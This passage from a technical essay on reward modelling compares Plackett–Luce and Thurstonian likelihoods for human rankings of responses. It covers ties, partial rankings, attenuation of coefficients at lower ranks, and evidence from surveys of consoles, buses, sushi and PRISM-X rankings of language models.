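A drawback of the missing constant is that the ranking likelihood stays the same if the model makes all the ranked responses less probable by the same factor and moves the probability to texts that nobody has ranked. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, found they had to add an ordinary next-word prediction loss to keep their models' ability to generate text from collapsing. Using normal noise would not prevent this, because the same shift also leaves a Thurstonian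 likelihood unchanged.

### Ties and partial rankings

Dropping ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did, can be harmless or harmful, depending on how the ties arise. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ranks language models by which questions they answer correctly, so each question produces a group of winners and a group of losers with no order inside either. One of its methods is the Davidson–Luce model, which gives a tie its own weight, based on the geometric mean of the tied items' weights. For B and C the three outcomes then have probabilities in the ratio

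w_B : w_C : δ√(w_B w_C),

where δ controls how common ties are. If δ is 0.5, B wins 62% of the comparisons in the running example, C wins 20%, and 18% are ties. Without the ties, B wins 75.2% of the rest, which is the correct Plackett–Luce figure. Dropping ties wastes data under this model but does not distort the rewards.

Under the threshold model, by contrast, dropping ties can exaggerate the gap between responses. Suppose the noise is normal and annotators report a tie whenever the utilities of B and C differ by less than 0.4. If the true gap is 1.11, B wins 65% of the time and C wins 20%. Without the ties, B wins 76% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted gap is 1.30. InstructGPT's annotators tied responses that seemed similar, which seems closer to the threshold model than to Davidson–Luce, so dropping the ties probably exaggerated the gaps between close responses.

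The threshold rule is hard to extend from pairs to rankings. A can be within 0.4 of B, and B within 0.4 of C, while A is more than 0.4 above C. The annotator would then tie A with B and B with C but rank A above C, which no ranking with ties can express. Summing over strict orders, as Allison and Christakis do, avoids the problem in both models.

For Plackett–Luce the sum has a shortcut when a group of tied responses stands above all the others. In the race, the tied responses must all arrive before the first of the rest. If A and B are tied above C, the probability is

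1 − w_C/(w_A + w_C) − w_C/(w_B + w_C) + w_C/(w_A + w_B + w_C) = 0.730,

which equals the sum of the probabilities of "A, B, C" and "B, A, C". The number of terms doubles with each additional tied response, but the number of orders grows much faster. Eight tied responses need 256 terms in place of 40,320 orders. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a method for training recommender systems, derives a formula of this inclusion–exclusion type for DPO and then replaces it with a simpler multinomial likelihood.

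With independent normal noise, the probability that one group ranks above another is a single integral over the level that separates them, so it takes no more computation than one step of the recursion. With correlated noise, the analyst can instead sum over orders, which is manageable for small groups.

The simplest partial ranking identifies only the best response, which reduces the Plackett–Luce likelihood to a single softmax. *STAIF* (2026), which trains language models to follow complex instructions, uses DPO with this likelihood, with one good response and several bad ones. In a Thurstonian model, the corresponding likelihood is the probability that the best response's utility exceeds all the others.

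Splitting partial rankings into pairs is riskier than splitting complete ones, because the outcome determines which pairs a partial ranking contains, while a complete ranking always contains every pair. Suppose annotators mark only the worst of three responses, and the analyst records that the other two beat it. Under Plackett–Luce, B comes last in 22.9% of the rankings in the running example and A in 4.1%, so A appears to beat B 85% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) describes weighting all implied pairs equally as common practice, and notes that the resulting error stays above a fixed level even with infinitely many rankings.

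Zhao and Xia's result implies that favourite-only data can be split into pairs without bias under Plackett–Luce. Under normal noise, splitting introduces bias. The partial likelihoods avoid this bias if their model is correct. When annotators often leave the bottom of the list unranked or tied, avoiding the bias is a better reason to use the whole-ranking likelihood than the few per cent of efficiency it gains on complete rankings.

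### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory supports collecting longer rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier guarantees, including those of Zhu and colleagues, did not improve as annotators ranked more options, and sometimes got worse. They prove a bound for a method that chooses which options to show. With T rankings of K options each, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(TK), ignoring logarithmic factors, so ranking four times as many options improves the guarantee as much as collecting four times as many rankings. The result assumes Plackett–Luce noise, so the same doubts apply about whether one person's comparisons are independent.

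The experiments are less clear. Blume and colleagues trained two video-captioning models on chains of captions in which a language model made each caption worse than the last by inserting one more error. Another language model scored the results on a ten-point scale, and DPO on the whole chain beat pairwise DPO on almost every measure, usually by 0.1 points or less. For one of the two models, people compared captions for 100 videos and preferred the version trained on whole chains 56% of the time, which is within the range of chance for so few videos.

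The pairwise version also used only the top two captions of each chain, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the likelihood from the effect of the amount of data. A fairer test in the same paper compared the Plackett–Luce loss with a hinge loss over all the pairs in a chain, which penalises a pair only when the model puts it in the wrong order. Plackett–Luce scored higher on six of eight measures, tied on one and lost on one, with no difference above 0.12. However, this test used a hinge loss instead of the logistic loss. The order of the captions was also certain by construction, so the test cannot show which model handles noise in human rankings better.

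The cleanest comparison is from robotics, in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026). A vision-language model ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close each was to completing a task. The researchers trained one reward model on the Plackett–Luce likelihood of these rankings and another on all the pairs inside them, with the same ranking size and number of queries. Training on the pairs gave the higher average success rate in six of the nine combinations of task and ranking size, and training on the whole rankings did in the other three.

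The largest difference was on a button-pressing task with rankings of five, where the arm succeeded in 26% of trials after training on whole rankings and 7% after training on pairs. The p-value was 0.045, or 0.405 after correcting for the nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues still suggest that keeping the full ranking can help with more candidates, but the evidence for this is weak. They also report that Lee, Yi and Oh, despite their theorem, got better results in practice by splitting rankings into pairs.

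These results are consistent with the efficiency calculation. At the ranking sizes in the robot experiment, splitting rankings into pairs is equivalent to losing 4% to 8% of the data under Plackett–Luce. The experiment could not have detected an effect that small, because each average came from only five training runs and many had standard errors above 10 percentage points. None of these experiments trained on human rankings of language-model responses. A developer with InstructGPT's data could do so by training on the same rankings with both losses, then comparing accuracy on new annotators' choices. With four responses per prompt, the test would have to detect the benefit of adding about 2,000 rankings to 31,000.

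## The lower ranks and the fit to human rankings

A developer who fits whole rankings also has to decide how much the order at the bottom of a list should count. The shape of the noise settles this. Suppose four responses currently have equal rewards, so that the gradient for each depends only on the place the annotator gave it. With the same noise variance in both models, the gradients are:

| Place | Plackett–Luce | Independent normal noise |
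|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Third | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Fourth | −1.08 | −0.80 |

The Plackett–Luce figures are the number of stages a response wins minus the number it was expected to win, which for second place is 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = 0.42. For normal noise, the highest of four draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the second highest is 0.30 above. Dividing these values by the noise's standard deviation of 1.283 gives 0.80 and 0.23.

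As with nine responses, Plackett–Luce gives the order of the bottom two more influence than the order of the top two, in this case three times as much. With normal noise, both orders have equal influence. Gumbel noise has a short left tail, so a response rarely comes last through bad luck, and a last place is strong evidence of a low reward. Giving the bottom two more influence is reasonable if annotators rank them as carefully as the top two.

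Suppose instead that annotators choose the best two responses carefully and put the other two in random order. If the rewards differ only slightly, the fitted Plackett–Luce coefficients are 26% too small, because the choice between the last two provides 26% of the information in a ranking of four. Splitting the same rankings into pairs reduces the error to 17%, because one of the six pairs is ordered at random. If the noise is normal and the analyst fits the independent-noise Thurstonian model, the error is 12%.

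### Coefficients that shrink as ranks are added

Marketing researchers encountered this problem in the early 1980s. The Plackett–Luce likelihood is a product of stages, so an analyst can fit the first choices alone, then the first two stages, and so on. If the model is correct, every fit estimates the same coefficients, and the extra stages only add precision. Chapman and Staelin showed in 1982 that the coefficients often change significantly with the number of ranks used. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, then observed that they often shrink steadily towards zero as each lower rank is added. This attenuation suggests that the noise grows further down the list.

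Hausman and Ruud's remedy gives each stage m its own multiplier s_m, so the softmax uses s_m × r in place of r, with s₁ = 1. A multiplier of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the noise. When the fitted multipliers fall from stage to stage, the usual interpretation is that people know what they like best but become tired, bored or unsure by the time they reach the options they like least. If so, the lower ranks are unreliable, and an analyst might do better to discard them.

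Yan and Yoo suggest instead that people are consistent and the analyst has assumed the wrong noise distribution. They also point out that no random utility model produces the formula with multipliers, whatever noise distribution is attached to a single set of utilities. Anyone who accepts the multipliers therefore has to assume that people react afresh at every stage.

### Attenuation without careless annotators

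Yan and Yoo demonstrate this with the running example, where A and B have true rewards of 2.221 and 1.111. The noise is independent and normal, and every simulated annotator ranks the responses by utility without error. A softmax fitted to a very large number of first choices gives A and B rewards of 2.326 and 1.304. Plackett–Luce fitted to the whole rankings gives 1.974 and 0.952, which are 15% and 27% lower even though the rankings contain no errors.

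The cause is visible in the second choices. The softmax reproduces the first choices exactly, with shares of 68.6%, 24.7% and 6.7%, and so implies a win rate for each pair. With normal noise, the second choices do not match these rates:

| Remaining pair | Win rate implied by first choices | Actual win rate at the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| B over C, after A came first | 79% | 70% |
| A over C, after B came first | 91% | 83% |
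| A over B, after C came first | 73% | 65% |

Every second choice is closer to even than the first choices imply. Under a model that requires the same odds at both stages, this is indistinguishable from extra noise at the second stage. The fitted rewards are a compromise between the two stages and predict neither correctly. For example, they predict that C ranks first in 9.3% of rankings, but the true figure is 6.7%.

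Some of the shrinkage is harmless, because the scale of the rewards is a convention. B's true reward lies halfway between those of C and A. Estimates from first choices place it 56% of the way from C to A, and estimates from whole rankings place it 48% of the way, so whole rankings recover the spacing better even though they shrink the gaps. Yan and Yoo's simulations also show that the extra ranks reduce random error. With 100 rankings, the typical error in A's reward is about 0.34 for whole rankings and 0.48 for first choices. With 500 rankings, the bias matters more, and the typical error is about 0.26 for whole rankings and 0.22 for first choices.

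Yan and Yoo then applied the standard test of whether people rank consistently, which compares the coefficients between stages. With Gumbel noise, the test rejected consistency in about 5% of simulated samples, as it should. With normal noise, it did so in 20% of samples of 100 rankings, 54% of samples of 300 and 78% of samples of 500, and the fitted multiplier for the second stage averaged about 0.67. These simulated annotators were perfectly consistent, so the test had detected a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Yan and Yoo recommend using it as a test of IIA.

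In the most realistic simulation, 1,195 people ranked four electricity suppliers, with rewards estimated from a real survey. The true coefficient for a well-known supplier was 1.06. With normal noise, the average estimate was 1.15 from first choices, 1.01 from the top two ranks and 0.92 from whole rankings.

The gradients make it possible to calculate how large the effect should be for lists of other lengths. When rewards differ only slightly and the noise is normal with the usual variance, Plackett–Luce multiplies the true coefficients by these factors:

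| Responses | First choices only | Whole rankings | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 23% |
| 6 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 40% |

Attenuation increases with list length, and fatigue would also cause this. With four responses, the 23% fall is close to the 26% fall that results when careful annotators with Gumbel noise give up after second place. The size of the attenuation is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

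The table is fairly reassuring for reward modelling, because most of the change is in the first-choice column. The factors from fitting whole rankings of four to nine responses differ by only 6%, so mixing the lengths should do little harm. For pairs taken from complete rankings, the factor is 0.88 at any length, because the chance that an annotator ranks one response above another does not depend on how many others they rank.

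A better check on the cause would be to fit one softmax to the first places and another, with the signs reversed, to the last places, and then compare their coefficients. If the noise is symmetric and annotators are careful throughout, the coefficients should be about equal. With Gumbel noise and four responses, the last places should give coefficients about 44% larger. Smaller coefficients from the last places would suggest carelessness or a long left tail. The check can still mislead, because Gumbel noise combined with moderate carelessness could also make the coefficients about equal.

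Another approach is to make the model more flexible. *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data* (Yoo, 2012) found that letting coefficients vary between people, as in mixed logit, reduces the instability without removing it. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) avoids choosing a noise distribution. With full rankings, its estimator allows the noise variances to differ between options and the noise terms to be correlated. The tradeoff is that the basic version converges slowly. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of rankings, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. A smoothed version converges faster.

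### Simulated noise, game consoles and buses

If the wrong noise distribution causes attenuation, a model with more suitable noise should reduce it. Nair and colleagues tested this first in their simulation study, using normal, uniform, logistic and Gumbel noise with the same variance and generating 50 data sets of 500 rankings for each. They fitted four models to every data set, using between one and seven ranks: Plackett–Luce, the independent-noise Thurstonian model, and a version of each with a multiplier for every rank.

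With normal, uniform and logistic noise, the Plackett–Luce coefficients shrank as ranks were added, and the Thurstonian coefficients shrank much less. Adding ranks also made Plackett–Luce worse at predicting the favourites in new data. With Gumbel noise, Plackett–Luce was stable, while the Thurstonian coefficients grew with each added rank and the model's predictions got worse. The versions with multipliers were stable in every case, but their estimates were less precise when they used many ranks.

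Nair and colleagues conclude that the Thurstonian model is more robust when its noise assumption is wrong. Their simulations do not quite support this, because three of the four noise distributions are symmetric, like the normal distribution the Thurstonian model assumes. The gradients for four responses suggest that each model is about equally sensitive to the noise the other assumes. Plackett–Luce coefficients are 23% lower when fitted to whole rankings than to first choices if the noise is normal, and Thurstonian coefficients are 22% higher if it is Gumbel. The simulations favour the Thurstonian model only if real noise is more often symmetric than skewed to the right.

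Data from real people bear on that question more directly. In the first of two surveys, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms, and the models predicted their rankings from hours spent playing and from which platforms they owned. The second contains 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses by operators of public light buses in Hong Kong. The buses differed in fuel, price, range, number of seats and other features. Both basic models have equal variances and the same number of parameters, so their log-likelihoods are directly comparable. Higher (less negative) values mean a better fit:

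| Log-likelihood | Plackett–Luce | Thurstonian | Plackett–Luce with multipliers | Thurstonian with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consoles, whole rankings | −517.4 | −507.3 | −513.1 | −506.4 |
| Buses, whole rankings | −2,489.5 | −2,416.7 | −2,419.9 | −2,402.5 |
| Buses, first places | −928.7 | −878.8 | −869.4 | −866.5 |
| Buses, last places | −1,141.8 | −1,135.1 | −1,161.1 | −1,147.0 |

The Thurstonian model fitted better in both surveys. A typical console ranking was 12% more probable under it than under Plackett–Luce, and a typical bus ranking was 8% more probable. Its advantage was largest for first places. On average, it gave the bus an operator ranked first a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.41 under Plackett–Luce. For the bus ranked last, the probabilities were 0.36 under the Thurstonian model and 0.37 under Plackett–Luce. This pattern is consistent with the rank weights,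 since Plackett–Luce concentrates its weight on the bottom of the list and fits the top less well.

However, a better fit for the Thurstonian model does not show that the noise is normal, because careless ordering of the lowest ranks also favours this model. Its likelihood depends less on that order than the Plackett–Luce likelihood does. For four responses with small reward differences and Gumbel noise, the Thurstonian model fits better than Plackett–Luce once annotators order the last two at random in about a third of rankings.

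The versions with multipliers provide a fairer test of the noise, since both can allow for carelessness. The Thurstonian version still fitted better, by 6.7 units of log-likelihood for the consoles and 17.4 for the buses, down from an original lead of 72.9 for the buses. Plackett–Luce can therefore match about three-quarters of the Thurstonian advantage in the bus data with two extra parameters. For a developer who has working Plackett–Luce code and cares mainly about which response people like best, adding multipliers may be enough.

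For the third and last choice between buses, Nair and colleagues report a log multiplier of −1.69 under Plackett–Luce and −0.84 under the Thurstonian model, or multipliers of 0.18 and 0.43. Much of the apparent unreliability disappears with normal noise, but the remaining attenuation is statistically significant. Some operators probably took less care over the buses they liked least, though correlated noise could have a similar effect.

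For the consoles, none of the Thurstonian multipliers differed significantly from 1. Nair and colleagues take this as very strong evidence that assuming the wrong noise caused the attenuation, but a sample of 91 students is too small to support so strong a claim. The logarithm of the last multiplier was −0.39 with a standard error of 0.71, which is compatible with both no carelessness and a great deal of it.

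The choice of model also affects substantive conclusions, such as how strongly the bus operators disliked liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) as a fuel. Their dislike was equivalent to a fuel price increase of 3.4 Hong Kong dollars under Plackett–Luce and 3.6 under the Thurstonian model. With multipliers that allow for differences between ranks, the figures are 4.1 and 3.9. These figures are ratios of coefficients, so the arbitrary scale cancels. Adding the multipliers changed the estimates more than replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise did.

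### Items that divide opinion

The surveys compare models with equal variances, but other studies let each item have its own variance, as in Thurstone's Case III. In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012), Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia fitted such a model to samples of 10 to 50 rankings from a sushi survey and an election. With 50 rankings, it beat Plackett–Luce with 95% confidence on both data sets in fit to the sample, predictions for new rankings, and the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The advantage is notable for such small samples because the model has 18 free parameters for ten kinds of sushi, compared with 9 for Plackett–Luce.

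To find the source of the improvement, Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, fitted the models to 5,000 rankings of the ten kinds of sushi and compared each pair's predicted and actual win rates. Plackett–Luce's predictions had clear errors, while those of the normal model with free variances were very close. Sea urchin had the largest variance, since people tend to love it or hate it, and tuna roll had the smallest.

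Differences in noise variance can produce win rates that Plackett–Luce cannot reproduce. Suppose responses A and B both have a reward 1 higher than C's. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for A and C and 3 for B, perhaps because B contains a risky joke. With normal noise, A and B each win half their comparisons with each other, but A beats C 76% of the time and B beats C only 62% of the time. Under Plackett–Luce, A and B must have the same weight to split their comparisons evenly, so they must beat C equally often.

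The Thurstonian model with independent noise and equal variances has the same limitation, as Mao and colleagues note in an appendix. Their result therefore supports unequal variances rather than the normal curve itself. A Gumbel model with a different spread for each item might have done as well, though it would lose the simple formula. A better match to win rates also doesn't guarantee much better predictions for individuals. In the later sushi test, even a full covariance matrix raised accuracy only from 66% to 68%.

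Mao and colleagues also studied rankings with a correct answer. In one task, people ordered four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. In the other, they ordered four pictures by the number of dots, around 200 in each. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets per level. About 20 people ranked each set, giving 3,200 rankings per task. The normal model with free variances again matched the win rates best.

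The fitted variances were more uniform in these tasks than for sushi. People disagree about the dot pictures because they misperceive them, and they misperceive similar pictures to a similar degree, whereas they disagree about sea urchin because their tastes differ. Rankings of language-model responses presumably mix the two kinds of disagreement, and the assumption of equal variances is easier to defend when annotators check arithmetic than when they judge poems.

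The puzzles also suggest why lower ranks can be unreliable even when annotators are careful and the model assumes the right shape of noise. People found it harder to compare two puzzles far from the solution than two close to it, even when the difference in moves was the same. Their orders were therefore less accurate towards the bottom, where the longest puzzles belonged, at every level of difficulty. An annotator could have the same trouble with two bad answers that fail in different ways, and discarding the lower ranks would not make those answers easier to compare.

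### Testing Plackett–Luce without a rival

An analyst can also test whether Plackett–Luce fits at all. Mollica and Tardella (2022), in *Remarkable properties for diagnostics and inference of ranking data modelling*, developed tests for an extended version of the model in which people may fill the places in any sequence, such as worst first, then best, then the middle. Ordinary Plackett–Luce is a special case of this extension, so an analyst who rejects the extended model must also reject the ordinary one.

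One of Mollica and Tardella's tests checks IIA directly. For each stage, it counts how often people pick one item before another when both are still available, and compares the count with the fixed odds that the model implies. Another test uses the number of times each item finishes in each place. To see how large a discrepancy chance alone could produce, they simulate 1,000 data sets from the fitted model and calculate the same statistics for each.

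On artificial data with 5 to 40 items and 300 to 600 rankings, the test based on places was the most powerful overall. The IIA test did about as well when the true model had normal noise with unequal variances and there were many items and rankings. With up to 20 items, none of the tests rejected a correct model too often.

The results on real data differed between two surveys. In one, 32 people ranked four salad dressings by tartness, and none of the five tests rejected the model, with p-values of 0.63 or more. This is weak support, because 32 rankings spread over 24 possible orders give the tests little power to reject any model. In the other, 143 graduates of an Israeli technical university ranked ten occupations by prestige, and four of the five tests rejected the model, including the IIA test, with a p-value of 0.025. The test that uses only first places did not reject it, so an analyst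 who checked only first choices would have missed the poor fit.

Mollica and Tardella then fitted a mixture of two groups to the occupation rankings. The larger group, an estimated 72% of the graduates, appeared to fill the list almost exactly from the bottom up, starting with foreman and technician. The smaller group worked roughly from the top down. Within each group the model no longer failed the IIA test, though it still failed two other tests in the larger group.

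Taken literally, the mixture describes how people went about the task, but it could equally describe the noise in their judgments. As in the running example, a mixture of the ordinary and reversed Plackett–Luce models comes close to symmetric noise. A Thurstonian model might therefore produce data like the occupations data, but Mollica and Tardella did not fit one, so the comparison remains open.

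Reward-model data would need a different version of the IIA test, because few people rank the same set of responses. A developer could group pairs from all prompts by their fitted reward gap, then compare how often the higher-reward response wins at each stage. Under Plackett–Luce, pairs with the same gap should have the same win rate early and late in the list. Lower win rates at later stages would suggest another noise distribution or carelessness, and the comparison of first and last places could help distinguish the two.

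### Rankings of language models

The PRISM-X rankings of four language models contain attenuation of a familiar size. Kirk and colleagues report odds ratios relative to a generic base model, from first places alone and from whole rankings:

| Model | First places | Whole rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on everyone's preferences | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuned with individual preferences | 1.70 | 1.40 |
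| Given personal information in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.77 |

On the logarithmic scale used for rewards, the two fine-tuned models' advantages over the base model shrink by 44% and 37%, while the prompted model's disadvantage grows slightly. These figures depend on the base model's position, so the gap between the most and least popular models better reflects the overall change. That gap falls by 20%, from 0.75 to 0.60.

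Normal noise without any carelessness should produce a fall of about 23% for four options with small differences in reward. Gumbel noise with a random order for the last two places should produce a fall of 26%. The standard errors of the two gaps are 0.07 and 0.05, so the data fit either explanation. The practical effect is small, since the most popular model would beat the least popular one 68% of the time according to the first places and 65% according to the whole rankings.

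The base model does better in the whole rankings than its share of first places would suggest, which means that it was rarely a favourite but also rarely came last. A smaller noise variance would explain this, as it did for the tuna roll. A generic model might plausibly provoke less disagreement than models that developers had tuned or prompted to suit particular tastes. Neither Plackett–Luce nor the equal-variance Thurstonian model can represent such a difference in variance.

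Kirk and colleagues did not fit a Thurstonian model. None of these studies fits both models to people's rankings of language-model responses, so the best direct evidence about which one suits such rankings still comes from data on consoles, buses and sushi. PRISM-X could provide a first test. Kirk and colleagues have released the data set, which contains about 2,100 rankings, although participants ranked whole conversations rather than single responses to one prompt.

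That should be enough to tell the two equal-variance models apart. If the noise is independent and normal, the rank weights and the reported odds ratios imply that the Thurstonian model's log-likelihood would be higher by about 10 units, give or take 4 or 5. If the noise is Gumbel, the Plackett–Luce model's should be higher by about 16. The analyst should also fit both models with a multiplier for each rank, since carelessness could otherwise be mistaken for normal noise. The analyst should then fit them with a separate variance for each language model, to see whether people really disagree less about the base model.
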